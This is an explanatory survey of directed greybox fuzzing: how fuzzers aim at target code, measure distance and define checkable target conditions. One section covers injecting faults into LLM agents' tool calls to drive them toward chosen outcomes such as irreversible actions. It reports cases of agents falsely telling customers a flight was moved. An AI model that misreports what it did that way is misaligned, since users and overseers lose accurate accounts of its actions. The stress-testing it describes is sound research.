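# Directed greybox fuzzing and the search for faults that lead agents to chosen outcomes

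## What directed fuzzing is and what it needs from a program

A fuzzer is a tool that tests a program by running it on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. Most fuzzers try to run as much of the program's code as they can. In directed greybox fuzzing, the tester names one or a few places in the code, and the fuzzer spends most of its time on inputs whose runs come closer to those targets. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and a tool for it, AFLGo, which extends the popular fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL).

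"Greybox" describes how much of the program's inner workings the fuzzer uses. A blackbox fuzzer only runs the program. A whitebox fuzzer analyses the code in depth and solves equations about it. A greybox fuzzer adds small pieces of recording code to the program but does no other analysis, so each run takes little computation.

### The fuzzing loop

The fuzzer starts with a few example inputs, called seeds. It picks one and assigns it an energy, which is the number of new inputs to make from it this round. The rule that sets the energy is called the power schedule. The fuzzer then makes the new inputs by mutating the seed (flipping bits, deleting or inserting chunks, trying boundary values) and runs the program on each. It sets aside any input that crashes the program, keeps as a new seed any input that reaches code no earlier input reached, and discards the rest. Then it picks another seed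 and repeats the process until time runs out.

The record of which code a run reached is coverage, and using it to decide which inputs to keep is coverage feedback. The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* shows why it matters with a tiny program that crashes only when its input begins with "bad!". In outline:

```
1  first character is not 'b'?   stop
2  second character is not 'a'?  stop
3  third character is not 'd'?   stop
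4  fourth character is not '!'?  stop
5  crash
```

A blackbox fuzzer tried 30,000 mutated versions of the seed "good" and never got past line 2. All four characters have to change to trigger the crash, and this fuzzer went back to "good" each time. A greybox fuzzer with the same mutations and the same number of tries got to line 4 because it kept "bo", "baof" and "bad4u", each of which passes one more check than the last. It still missed the crash. Another greybox campaign on the same program found it within 10,000 inputs, so the result of a single run depends a good deal on luck.

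Each numbered line of the outline is roughly a basic block, a straight run of instructions with a branch only at its end. A control-flow graph has an arrow from each block to every block that can follow it. In this program's graph, each block leads either to the next one or to an exit. A call graph has functions as its nodes and calls as its arrows. The Fuzzing Book has a second toy program, built from a drawing of a maze with one function per tile, and its call graph is more or less a map of the maze.

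The fuzzer uses instrumentation, extra recording code that a compiler usually inserts, to find out which arrows a run followed. In AFL, every jump between two blocks updates a counter in a 64-kilobyte table, and the two blocks' addresses determine which counter. Different jumps can land on the same counter, so the record is approximate, as Ralli and Coppa (2026) explain in *BullsEye*, a paper on fuzzing the software inside routers and cameras. This design trades accuracy for speed, and AFLGo, which is built on it, runs several thousand inputs a second.

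The toy program's bug makes it crash, but real memory errors often have no visible effect. A program that reads past the end of a buffer usually gets whatever bytes are there and keeps running. Testers therefore add a sanitizer. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which inserts checks around memory accesses during compilation and crashes the program at a bad one (Trail of Bits, *Understanding AddressSanitizer*, 2024). *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Böck, 2015) puts its slowdown at about 1.8 times, compared with roughly 20 times for the older tool Valgrind, and that difference makes AddressSanitizer practical to use across millions of runs. The sanitizer serves as the oracle, the check that decides whether a run showed the bug.

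### Why aim at one place

Plain coverage feedback has no preference between one new branch and another. Often the tester does. Böhme and colleagues list four cases:

- In patch testing, the targets are the lines that a programmer has just changed, since a fresh change is a likely place for a fresh bug.
- In crash reproduction, a user's machine has sent in a crash report with the list of functions active at the time, but without the input, which might be private. The developers aim at those functions to recreate the crash.
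- A static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, has flagged a line as dangerous. An input that reaches the line and triggers the fault proves the warning right.
- To find data leaks, the tester aims at the places where private information enters the program and at the sinks, the sensitive calls through which it could get out.

Directed fuzzing could be widely used to check static-analysis warnings. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, notes that sorting through these warnings by hand can take more developer time than the defects are worth. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a system for finding and sorting vulnerabilities, gives the locations in static-analysis reports to a directed fuzzer as targets. Ralli and Coppa instead use directed fuzzing to check whether a particular router's configuration exposes a publicly known vulnerability in the old third-party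 code that device makers ship.

In the toy program, the target would be line 5. "bad4u" is one check away from it and "good" is four away, so a directed fuzzer should make more new inputs from "bad4u". This preference is almost the only change to the fuzzing loop. Before fuzzing starts, AFLGo uses the two graphs to compute the distance from every basic block to the target. It then averages those distances over the blocks that a run visits and gradually shifts energy toward the seeds nearest the target. The instrumentation needs only sixteen more bytes of shared memory, for a running total and a count.

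This low computing overhead depends on the program. The target has to correspond to a place in the code, and the graphs have to be available before the first run. Runs have to be fast because the method needs a great many of them. It also helps if the program always follows the same path for the same input. When Böck fuzzed an encryption library, he changed its random number generator to produce only ones. The change made no noticeable difference to his search time, but he still recommends removing such randomness.

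Definitions of directed fuzzing differ on whether the goal is only to reach a target or also to trigger a bug there. Böhme and colleagues define the goal as reaching the chosen locations. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) sets a stricter goal of finding, in the shortest possible time, an input that crashes the program at the target.

### Solving for a path or searching for one

Before AFLGo, directed testing was mostly done with directed symbolic execution. A symbolic execution engine follows a path through the program and builds a logical formula for the conditions an input must meet to take that path. For line 5 of the toy program, the formula requires the first four characters to be "b", "a", "d" and "!", in that order. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, returns "bad!" at once, while the fuzzers above failed to find it in 30,000 tries.

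On real software the formulas are long, and the engine must repeat the slow analysis behind them for each new path. Many paths are also infeasible (no input can take them), so the engine has to work toward the target in stages. *KATCH* (Marinescu and Cadar, 2013) does this for patches. It starts from the existing test input whose run came closest to a changed block and finds the branch where that run turned away. Then it takes the formula for the path up to that branch, adds the negated branch condition, and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies both.

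Directed greybox fuzzing treats the same task as optimization. It tries to minimize the distance to the target by running many inputs and favouring those that get closer, without solving any formulas. A greybox fuzzer can run several orders of magnitude more inputs in the same time as a symbolic engine. However, it doesn't analyse the conditions an input must satisfy, so a check for one exact four-byte value, which is trivial for a solver, is very hard to pass by random mutation.

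Böhme and colleagues compared the two approaches on Heartbleed, a security hole in OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL's Heartbeat feature lets one side send a short message, which the other side sends back. The message includes its own length, and OpenSSL copied that many bytes into the reply without checking. Anyone who sent one byte and declared 64 kilobytes got back up to 64 kilobytes of the other machine's private memory. Heartbleed is close to an ideal case for patch testing because the faulty change, made on New Year's Eve 2011, was a little over 500 lines in a library of almost half a million, and nobody reported the hole for two years.

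Heartbleed also shows why a fuzzer can reach the faulty line without exposing the bug. Any heartbeat request that states its length correctly runs the faulty copy instruction and does no harm. To trigger the bug, the request must claim a longer payload than it contains. Even then the server does not normally crash, so the fuzzer would not detect the fault without a sanitizer.

Katch found 11 changed blocks that it could target and that the existing tests did not cover. Its single run had not exposed Heartbleed after 24 hours. AFLGo, started from the same seeds, exposed it in all 30 of its runs, in a mean time of 19 minutes 19 seconds and a median of 17 minutes 4 seconds. The uneven number of runs matters little, since AFLGo's search is random and needs repetition, while Katch's is systematic. On the larger set of patches originally used to test Katch, AFLGo covered 13% more targets in the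 same time and found 13 bugs that Katch missed. Each tool reached targets the other did not, and together they covered up to 42% more than either did alone.

The comparison doesn't show that direction saved time on Heartbleed, because it included no undirected fuzzer. Böck had already found the bug in about six hours in 2015, using AFL, an undirected fuzzer, with AddressSanitizer. The AFLGo experiments reused his setup and seeds. The LLVM compiler project (2015) reported that its undirected fuzzer, LibFuzzer, found Heartbleed in less than a minute. These times come from different machines and different versions of the tools, so they don't show which fuzzer is faster.

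AFLGo's settings also suggest that steering contributed little to the Heartbleed result. Böhme and colleagues set it to become fully greedy only after 20 hours. At 19 minutes, when it found the bug, their energy formula gives the seed closest to the target only about 18% more new inputs than plain AFL would. The result is good evidence that fast random search can beat slow exact reasoning, but weak evidence that steering helps. The paper's direct comparisons of AFLGo with plain AFL used other programs.

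### Agents, tool calls and injected faults

A language-model agent is a language model with software that lets it act. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, such as looking up a reservation or changing a flight. The software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next step. The trajectory is the complete record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the outside world when the run ends. For example, an agent may tell a customer that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. Agents also vary from run to run. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same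 state only 63.3% of the time, even when nothing went wrong.

An injected fault is an error that a tester deliberately introduces at a tool call. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an intervention that makes a tool convey something false about a fact while the true record differs. In its airline example, the tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has changed nothing. In one run, the agent tells the customer the flight has moved before reading the unchanged booking. In another, it reads the booking first and still makes the same false claim. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) uses cruder faults. It injects error messages, delays, garbled values and calls that never return, in proportions drawn from bug reports on public tool servers, and average task-completion scores fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out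 of 10. Faults that look like normal output are harder for agents to catch. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time and a plausible wrong value 58.8% of the time. When nothing was wrong, they raised a false alarm 26.8% of the time.

Iannillo and colleagues draw their faults at random from a fixed mix, and Kraishan injects one fault per run at a point set in advance, so neither steers toward a particular outcome. A directed version would start from an outcome the tester fears, such as an irreversible action or the agent abandoning a task it could still finish. It would then search for a fault schedule (the list of which fault goes into which tool call) that brings the outcome about. It is an open question whether directed fuzzing can work for this search, because an agent lacks most of what made the method efficient for programs. An agent's next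 step comes from a model's sampled text, so there is no control-flow graph from which to compute a distance, and the same schedule can lead to different trajectories. Runs are also slow. Iannillo and colleagues needed about 58 hours for 1,350 runs, or about two and a half minutes each, and AFLGo could try several hundred thousand inputs in the time one run takes.

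## Choosing a target and stating it as a checkable condition

If the bug is far from the target, a directed fuzzer will probably do worse than one that explores the whole program. So before the first run, the tester has to choose a target and decide what must happen there for the search to count as a success.

### Where targets come from

Sometimes the tester already has a target, such as a patch, a static analyser's warning or a crash report's stack trace (the list of active functions). Otherwise, the tester has to guess which code is likely to be faulty. One method is to aim at recently changed code. Another is to count the checks that a sanitizer inserts into each function, because it adds them at operations that can go wrong. A tester can also use code metrics, which are simple counts of features such as loops, parameters and nested if-statements.

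Weissberg, Imgrund and colleagues compared these methods in *SoK* (2024). They first reviewed 25 papers on directed fuzzing and found that only 14 gave target selection much attention. The others took their targets from earlier papers or from the stack traces of known crashes.

For the comparison, the researchers treated target selection as a search engine problem. Each method ranks all the functions in a program, and a good ranking puts the functions involved in a real crash near the top. The crashes came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. OSS-Fuzz publishes the crashing inputs but neither the stack traces nor the exact versions of the code, so the researchers rebuilt older and older versions of each project until the input crashed one. This gave them 1,621 reproducible crashes in 97 C and C++ projects. A function counted as relevant if it was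 in the stack trace, except for functions such as "main" that are in nearly every trace.

They scored the first k functions of each ranking with a standard measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain:

```
score = (1 / best possible sum) × sum over ranks i = 1..k of  r(i) / log2(i + 1)
```

r(i) is 1 if the function at rank i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If only one function is relevant, the score is 1 when that function is at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 3, and 1/3 at rank 7. Often only some of the functions in a trace cause the crash, so the researchers calculated the score twice, once counting every function in the trace and once counting only the first one that the method found.

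Simple code metrics performed best. The top method, Leopard-V, adds up eleven counts for each function, including its parameters, the variables it uses in pointer arithmetic and its if-statements without an "else". Its top-ranked function was in the crash's stack trace 13% of the time. For lists of 25 functions or more, Leopard-V and a related metric based on loops and branching outperformed all the other methods. Sanitizer checks, recent changes and two machine-learning models came next, followed by two static analysers. A third machine-learning model did no better than a random order.

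The best method also depends on how many targets the fuzzer can use. Targeting recent changes worked fairly well with long lists of targets but poorly with short ones. This works against AFLGo, which needs a limited set of targets and treats them all as equally important. AFLChurn instead weights every line by how recently it changed. In one test, AFLChurn exposed a crash in about two hours, while AFLGo, aimed at recent changes, took more than three. Weissberg and colleagues suggest that the tools' different use of targets explains part of the gap.

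The 13% figure means that a tester who aimed only at the top-ranked function would miss about seven times in eight. The study ran no fuzzers on these rankings, so it shows which methods find crash sites but not how much time they save. A stack trace can leave out the function that caused the damage. The crashes are also all ones that OSS-Fuzz had already found. The machine learning results are dated, since the language model that did best has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

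### Reaching a line without triggering the fault

As with Heartbleed, even the right line is often too weak a target. Take this program:

```
1  read a whole number i from the input
2  if i is below 0, stop
3  print entry i of a table with 10 entries, numbered 0 to 9
```

The inputs 4 and 12 both reach line 3, but only 12 makes the program read past the end of the table. If the target is "line 3", both inputs have a distance of zero, so the distance doesn't guide a fuzzer that has found 4 toward larger numbers. A better target is "line 3, with i greater than 9".

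*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a condition a canary. The tester adds it to the program as an explicit check, so it both defines the target and serves as the oracle. AddressSanitizer's checks do roughly the same job for memory errors. For Heartbleed, the canary would be the condition that a message's stated length exceeds its actual length. An agent outcome such as a deleted record has no line of code to aim at, so the target has to be a condition from the start.

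Writing a good canary requires understanding the bug, and people sometimes get it wrong. Magma, a widely used set of known bugs for testing fuzzers, has handwritten canaries. Zhu and colleagues gave a language model 28 of Magma's security patches and asked it for conditions that the old code could satisfy and the patched code could not. In 27 cases the model's condition was equivalent to the handwritten one.

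The remaining case was a bug in the database SQLite that removed quotation marks from names when it should have left them alone. Magma's canary counted the bug as triggered even for names without quotation marks, where it does no harm, while the model's canary required a quoted name. Results from Magma's canary on that bug may therefore include runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Ordered events

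Many bugs depend on what the program did earlier. A use-after-free bug occurs only when the program reserves a block of memory, releases it, and then uses that same block through an old pointer. Like many memory errors, it often causes no crash.

*Binary-level Directed Fuzzing for Use-After-Free Vulnerabilities*, by Nguyen, Bardin and colleagues, presents UAFuzz, a fuzzer for use-after-free bugs. The tester gives it a bug report from a tool such as Valgrind, with one stack trace each for the memory's allocation, its release and its later use. UAFuzz merges the traces into a single ordered list of code locations, which becomes the target. During each run, it tracks how many of those locations the program visits in the right order before departing from the list.

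A toy program in the UAFuzz paper shows why the order matters. To trigger the reported bug, an input needs "A" as its first character for the allocation, "F" as its second for the release and "U" as its third for the later use. Starting from an empty file, AFL quickly finds "AAAA", "FFFF" and "UUUU", which cover one event each. It then discards "AFAA" because that input runs no new code. UAFuzz keeps "AFAA" because it covers the first four of the five locations in order, and from there reaches "AFUA", which triggers the bug. UAFuzz found the bug within 20 minutes, while AFLGo had not found it after two hours.

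A strict count can't distinguish two inputs that both go wrong at the first step. UAFuzz breaks ties by counting how many of the three events happened in order, and then how many listed locations the run visited in any order. The input "ABUA" scores 2 on the strict count, 1 on the event count and 3 on the any-order count.

The locations alone don't prove that all three events involved the same block of memory. When a run covers the three events in order, UAFuzz sends the input to Valgrind for confirmation. Only about 9% of inputs needed this slow check.

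On 13 known bugs, UAFuzz had 34% more successful runs than the next best fuzzer and needed half the total time. That competitor was a version of AFLGo that Nguyen and colleagues had themselves rebuilt to work without source code, so the comparison depends partly on how well they rebuilt it.

### A required program state

A target can also specify how the program reached a location. Suppose two functions call a third, "copy", and only one of them checks the length of the data first. If the target is just a line inside "copy", reaching it by either route counts as success, although only the unchecked route leads to the bug.

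*SDFuzz* (Li, Meng and Zhang, 2024) uses the whole stack of active calls as the target, called the target state. Each entry is a function and the line that called it. SDFuzz takes the entries automatically from a crash report or a static analyser's output. During a run, it tracks calls to these functions and compares the current stack with the required one. If the first two of three calls match, the run scores two thirds. For a use-after-free bug, the run must reach several target states in order, such as one for the release and one for the later use. SDFuzz also ends runs that can no longer match.

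SDFuzz uses "state" in a narrow sense that excludes the values of variables. In the table example, it could steer toward the right call of the printing function, but it would reach an index above 9 only by chance, and it would still need a sanitizer to detect the fault.

SDFuzz exposed 44 of 45 known bugs within 24 hours, and AFLGo exposed 36. On the bugs that both exposed, SDFuzz was 2.83 times as fast on average. When Li and colleagues gave SDFuzz only the bug's location as its target, it exposed 36 bugs, with an average speedup of 1.87 over AFLGo. This suggests that the call stack helped, but the comparison probably exaggerates how much, since the location-only version sometimes ended runs that could still have succeeded.

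The call stack also gives SDFuzz a route that has already led to the crash, whereas AFLGo has to find one. Using the stack is reasonable for reproducing crashes if the report includes it, as the reports did for 191 of 259 past crashes in four programs. A new patch usually comes without a call stack.

Warnings from a static analyser are a harder test because the reported execution path may be impossible. Li and colleagues converted 159 warnings into target states, fuzzed each for 12 hours, and confirmed four as real bugs. The other 155 remain undecided because fuzzing can't show that a warning is wrong.

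### A property of the whole run

Some faults involve something the program fails to do. For example, the File Transfer Protocol (FTP) standard requires a server to send error code 552 when an upload exceeds the user's storage quota. If a server omits this reply, the omission does not occur at any single line of code.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Linear-time Temporal Logic guided Greybox Fuzzing*, built LTL-Fuzzer for such cases. Linear-time temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events in a run. In it, F means "at some point from now on" and G means "at every point from now on". A violation of the quota rule looks like this:

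```
F( a and F( o and G( not n ) ) )

a: the quota is switched on
o: the user's files exceed the quota
n: the server sends code 552
```

In words, the quota is on at some point, the files exceed it then or later, and from that moment the server never sends the reply code. The tester writes the rule and lists the lines of code where each event can occur. One of the researchers did this for Pure-FTPd, an FTP server, in 20 minutes.

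LTL-Fuzzer turns the violation into an automaton, a small diagram of states with arrows between them. A run starts in state 0, moves to state 1 when event a occurs, and then to state 2 when o occurs. It stays there as long as n does not occur. Code inserted at the listed lines reports each event to a monitor, which follows the run through the diagram.

The diagram also guides the search. When an input gets the monitor to a later state, LTL-Fuzzer saves the part of the input that the program had read by then. It takes a line for the next event as its new target and uses AFLGo's method to look for a continuation that reaches it. To choose among the saved beginnings, it calculates a score:

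```
score = steps taken / (steps taken + steps remaining) + 1 / length of the saved input
```

Short inputs that have come a long way through the diagram score highest.

Checking the quota rule raises another problem, since a finite run can't prove that the reply will never come. LTL-Fuzzer therefore looks for repeated program states. Each time execution enters a loop, it records a fingerprint of the program's memory and registers. If the same fingerprint recurs while the monitor is in state 2, LTL-Fuzzer treats the loop as one the program could repeat forever. This works only if the program always responds to the same input in the same way. The choice of what to fingerprint also matters, because a fingerprint that includes a clock will never repeat, and one that leaves out an important variable can repeat even though the program's state has changed.

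LTL-Fuzzer reported a violation of the quota rule in Pure-FTPd. The researchers made the uploaded file longer and saw the loop repeat. An unreachable assignment in the quota check caused the violation, and the developers confirmed the bug.

LTL-Fuzzer found violations of all 14 rules that the researchers had written from known security holes, in an average of 1.91 hours. AFLGo found violations of five. When the researchers gave AFLGo LTL-Fuzzer's monitor as the oracle, but not LTL-Fuzzer's guidance, it found 12 in an average of 6.57 hours. So most of the gain came from recognising violations. The guidance added two more and made the search about 3.4 times as fast.

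Heartbleed was among the 14. AFLGo took 19 minutes on average to expose it in Böhme and colleagues' experiment, but failed to expose it in any of its ten 24-hour runs in Meng and colleagues' later one. The two experiments used different seeds and targets, and the check for the fault may have differed too. Meng and colleagues picked AFLGo's target at random from the lines connected with a violation, which may not have suited AFLGo.

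They also wrote 50 rules from the published standards of several internet protocols and found 15 previously unreported bugs. Rules like these are the most expressive of these kinds of target, since they can cover order, the values of variables and things that never happen. However, the tester has to write every rule by hand, and a mistake in a rule or its list of lines can produce false alarms.

### Intermediate conditions

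A fuzzer can detect when it has reached a precise target, but the target may provide little guidance along the way. Zhu and colleagues built Locus to provide more. It uses a language model to write intermediate conditions that a run must meet before it can trigger the target, and inserts them into the program.

Their main example is a bug in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. A PNG file consists of chunks, and one optional chunk holds the palette, a list of the image's colours. The bug occurs when the palette has too many entries. The library reads the chunks in a loop with a separate branch for each type, and in the control-flow graph these branches are all equally far from the faulty function. A fuzzer that relies on this distance therefore does not prioritise files with a palette.

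The model first required the file to contain a palette, and placed this check just before the call to the faulty function. The check was correct but almost useless, because the program made a similar one right afterwards. The model then moved it to the end of the reading loop, and finally to the branch that handles image data. The PNG standard requires the palette to come before the image data, so a file that has no palette by then can't trigger the bug, and the program exits at once. This small change cut AFLGo's average time to trigger the bug from about 20 hours to two and a half.

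Locus follows the same steps for other targets. The model can search the code, look up which functions call which, and find where the program uses a variable. It proposes a condition and tries to move it closer to the start of the program, so that runs that can't reach the target end sooner. Each condition adds a new branch, so an ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer will keep an input that satisfies it. Because the conditions are part of the source code, Locus works with many fuzzers.

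Locus checks that each condition compiles, then uses a symbolic execution engine to look for a path that violates the condition but still satisfies the canary. If the engine finds one, the condition is too strict because it would block a run that triggers the bug, and the model has to revise it. A condition may still let through runs that don't trigger the bug.

Across eight fuzzers, Locus made the search 41.6 times as fast on average. This figure is the plain mean of the eight fuzzers' average speedups, including 214.2 for SelectFuzz. The mean of the other seven is about 17. SelectFuzz's average is high because of a handful of bugs with very large speedups, up to 1,725 times. Its median speedup, over the 21 bugs it found with or without Locus, is only 2.9. For AFLGo, the median is about 3.7.

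These times also leave out preparation. Writing and checking the conditions took between 8 and 23 minutes on average, depending on the library, and the language model cost about 72 cents per target. In the most extreme case, SelectFuzz's time fell from more than two hours to five seconds. If a tester ran that search only once and counted all the preparation, the speedup would still be about 11 times, a gain that matters more for bugs that take hours to find. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of *Locus*, report nine previously unpatched bugs found with its help, three of which have pending fixes.

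The program exits whenever a run fails the condition, so a wrong condition can block inputs that trigger the bug. If it blocks some of them, the search takes longer. If it blocks all of them, the fuzzer can never succeed, and the result looks the same as if the bug did not exist.

Zhu and colleagues measured this by leaving out the symbolic check for five bugs. SelectFuzz found all five without Locus, but with the unchecked conditions it missed three within 24 hours. Another fuzzer, AFL++, found a bug in the image library libtiff in 43 minutes without conditions, in more than nine hours with unchecked conditions, and in 11 minutes with checked ones. Both fuzzers were faster on all five bugs with checked conditions than with none.

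Correct conditions can also slow a search slightly if evaluating them takes more time than they save by what they rule out. This may be why AFLGo took up to twice as long on two PHP bugs, although it found both in under five minutes.

The symbolic check doesn't prove that a condition is correct, because programs with loops can have too many paths to explore and the engine may miss a path that shows the condition is wrong. If a fuzzer finds nothing with Locus's conditions in place, the tester would have to run it again without them before treating the result as evidence that the bug can't be triggered.

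## Measuring how far an input is from the target

Nearly every input a directed fuzzer tries will miss the target, so the fuzzer needs a number that measures how close each one came. AFLGo calculates this number in stages, first for functions, then for basic blocks, and finally for whole runs.

### AFLGo's distance

The distance from one function to another is the number of calls on the shortest path between them in the call graph. If "main" calls "decode" and "decode" calls "copy", then "main" is 2 away from "copy". When there are several targets, AFLGo combines a function's distances (d1, d2 and so on) to all the target functions it can reach:

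```
function distance = 1 / (1/d1 + 1/d2 + ...)
```

With a single target, this is simply d1. A basic block's distance then depends on what the block does:

```
target block:                                      0
calling block (calls a function that can
reach a target):                                   10 × the called function's distance
any other block:                                   steps to a calling block

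+ the calling block's distance
```

A step is one edge in the function's control-flow graph. If a block calls several functions that can reach a target, AFLGo uses the nearest one. If a function contains several calling blocks, AFLGo combines their sums with the same formula of inverses. A block with no path to a target has no distance.

The factor of 10 roughly allows for the blocks that a run passes through inside each function. Joining the graphs of all the functions into one and counting the blocks would be more exact. Böhme and colleagues tried this first, but building the joint graph took several hours, and computing the distances in it could take several more. Keeping the graphs separate and using the factor reduces the work for n functions of m blocks each from the order of n²m² to n² + nm², and the preparation then took a few minutes.

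The distance of a seed is the mean distance of the blocks in its run. AFLGo finally rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

```
normalized distance = (seed's distance − smallest) / (largest − smallest)
```

The smallest and largest values are those among the seeds the fuzzer has kept. AFLGo uses the normalized distance to set each seed's energy.

### An example by hand

Suppose a program reads files made of text records and pictures, and the target is in the function "copy":

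```
main      A  read the file header
          B  read the next record
               none left: stop    text: go to C    picture: go to E
          C  store the text
          D  count the record, go back to B
          E  call decode, then stop
decode    F  is the picture too large?
               yes: return    no: go to G
          G  call palette
palette      calls copy
copy         contains the target
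```

"palette" is one call away from "copy" and "decode" is two, so G has a distance of 10 and E has a distance of 20. The other blocks follow by counting steps:

| Block | Distance |
|---|---|
| A | 2 steps to E + 20 = 22 |
| B | 1 step to E + 20 = 21 |
| C | 3 steps to E + 20 = 23 |
| D | 2 steps to E + 20 = 22 |
| E | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| F | 1 step to G + 10 = 11 |
| G | 10 × 1 = 10 |

The first input is a file with only a header. It runs A and B, so its distance is (22 + 21) / 2 = 21.5. The second input has a header and one oversized picture. It runs A, B, E and F, so its distance is (22 + 21 + 20 + 11) / 4 = 18.5. The second input is rightly closer, since it fails only at the size check.

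If these are the only two seeds, their normalized distances are 1 and 0. A value of 0 therefore marks the closest seed so far, which may still be far from the target. The values also change as the fuzzer finds new seeds. If a larger version of the program had more remote code and the fuzzer kept a seed with a distance of 40, the header-only file's normalized distance would drop from 1 to 0.14, even though the file is the same.

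The distance is undefined for the block that calls "copy", because the formula would have to divide by the distance from "copy" to itself, which is 0. This doesn't affect either input here, since neither enters "palette".

### The missing count

Böhme and colleagues call their formula a harmonic mean. They chose it to favour a function that is close to one target over one that is midway between two. If one function is 1 and 3 calls away from two targets, and another is 2 calls away from both, each has an ordinary average distance of 2. Their formula gives 3/4 for the first and 1 for the second.

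A true harmonic mean would also multiply by the number of targets, giving 1.5 and 2. Leaving out this count doesn't change how functions rank when they can all reach the same number of targets, but otherwise it can change the ranking a lot. A function 10 calls away from each of 20 targets gets a distance of 10/20 = 0.5, while a function one call away from a single target gets 1. The formula thus makes code near the start of a program look close to the targets, because almost everything is reachable from there.

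The same thing can happen with one target, because AFLGo also uses the formula to combine calls within a function. Suppose "main" had a second block that called "decode", also one step after B. Both calling blocks would have a distance of 20, but B's distance would be 1 / (1/21 + 1/21) = 10.5, so a run going from B to either call would seem to move away from the target. If the formula included the count, B's distance would stay at 21. AFLGo has this problem in practice only if its code follows the printed formula.

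### Long runs and long routes

The average can mislead even when every block's distance is right. Suppose a third input has ten text records followed by an oversized picture. It gets as far as the second input, but each text record makes the program run B, C and D again. AFLGo's recording code adds a block's distance every time the block runs, so the total is 734 over 34 block executions, or an average of 21.6. That is slightly worse than the header-only file's 21.5, so AFLGo would favor the header-only file over an input that is a single check away from the route to the target.

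A long route can have the same effect without any loop. Chen, Xue and colleagues, in *Hawkeye*, describe a crash in "nm", a tool that lists the names in a compiled program. An earlier bug fix had been incomplete, and one function could still use an empty pointer. A simplified version of the program has a short route to that function T and a longer one that leads to the crash:

```
crashing run:                 a → b → c → d → T     (2 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 1.6
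harmless run through T:       a → e → T             (2 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1
run that never reaches T:     a → e → f             (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5
```

The letters stand for functions, and f has no path to T, so the average excludes it. The crashing run ranks last, behind a run that never reaches the target.

Hawkeye adds a second score, which measures how much of the code leading to the target a run covers. It first collects every function that can reach the target, here a, b, c, d, e and T. It adds up the inverse distances of the collected functions that the run visits, and divides the sum by the number of functions in the collection, the run, or both. If each call counts as 1 and T is left out (its distance of 0 has no inverse), the crashing run scores 0.39 and the harmless run through T scores 0.25. Hawkeye multiplies this score by one minus the normalized distance, so that a run on a long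 route can still outscore one on a short route.

The similarity is also biased, because a run that passes through many of the collected functions can score well without reaching the target. Chen and colleagues accept this because they expect a few mutations to turn such a run toward the target.

Hawkeye also changes the distances themselves. AFLGo counts every call as 1, but a function that calls another in both branches of an if-statement is certain to call it, while a call in one branch may never happen. Hawkeye therefore gives a call this length:

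```
call length = (2N + 1) / 2N × (2B + 1) / 2B

N: number of places where the caller calls the function
B: number of basic blocks that contain such a call
```

A single call has a length of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Two calls in separate branches reduce the length to 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56.

Indirect calls, where the program looks up which function to call while it runs, are a more serious problem because AFLGo's call graph leaves them out. If the only calls to the target function are indirect, no other function has a distance to it, and the fuzzer has no direction. Such calls are common, making up 44% of the function calls in the code of the image library libpng. Hawkeye adds the missing arrows to the graph using pointer analysis, which works out which functions a pointer might refer to.

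In Chen and colleagues' tests, Hawkeye reproduced the "nm" crash in three of ten 24-hour runs, while AFL and AFLGo never did. On one bug in a small JavaScript engine, Hawkeye reduced the average time from about three and a half hours with AFLGo to half an hour. Plain AFL also took almost three and a half hours on that bug, so AFLGo's distance measure brought no benefit there.

Chen and colleagues also built a fuzzer that combined Hawkeye's improved distances with AFLGo's way of using them, and tested it on four bugs in a text-search library. It took 228 seconds on one bug, compared with 372 for AFL, and about as long as AFL on two others. On the fourth, it succeeded in three of eight runs, while AFL succeeded in one and the full Hawkeye in seven. So the more accurate distances helped a little, but much of the gain came from the similarity score and from Hawkeye's changes to how it orders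 and mutates seeds.

### Where a run turns away

According to *DAFL*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues, the later fuzzer WindRanger averages distance over only the blocks where a run leaves the routes to the target, known as deviation basic blocks. In the example above, the header-only file leaves at B, which has a distance of 21. The other two files leave at F, which has a distance of 11, however many text records come first. WindRanger would therefore sensibly rank those two files as closer to the target than the header-only file.

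It can still go wrong when the program's main loop is more complicated. Kim and colleagues show this with "swftophp", a program that reads Flash animation files. To trigger one of its bugs, a file needs a record of type 46 that contains a number too large for an eight-entry table. One malformed file ends the program at the first check in the main loop. Another is well formed up to that point and fails a later check. The second file is more useful, but both distances favour the first:

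| | File that fails at once | File that gets further |
|---|---|---|
| AFLGo (lower is better) | 34.5 | 36.75 |
| WindRanger (lower is better) | 34 | 45 |
| DAFL (higher is better) | 1 | 2 |

DAFL, Kim and colleagues' own fuzzer, gets the order right by following data instead of control flow. It builds a graph with an arrow from each place where the program sets a value to each place where it uses that value. Starting from the target, it traces the arrows backwards and keeps only the code that supplies values to the target. Each remaining point gets a score:

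```
score = distance of the farthest point − distance of this point + 1
```

The farthest points score 1, and the target scores the highest. A seed's score is the sum of the scores of all the points its run covers, so running unrelated code doesn't lower it. A loop in the program causes no problem unless the data flow is circular.

To keep the graph small, DAFL leaves out calculations that only determine where a value is stored. It also limits the coverage feedback. For this bug in "swftophp", DAFL records coverage in only four of the 389 functions reachable from the start of the program, and it no longer keeps an input as a seed for reaching new code anywhere else.

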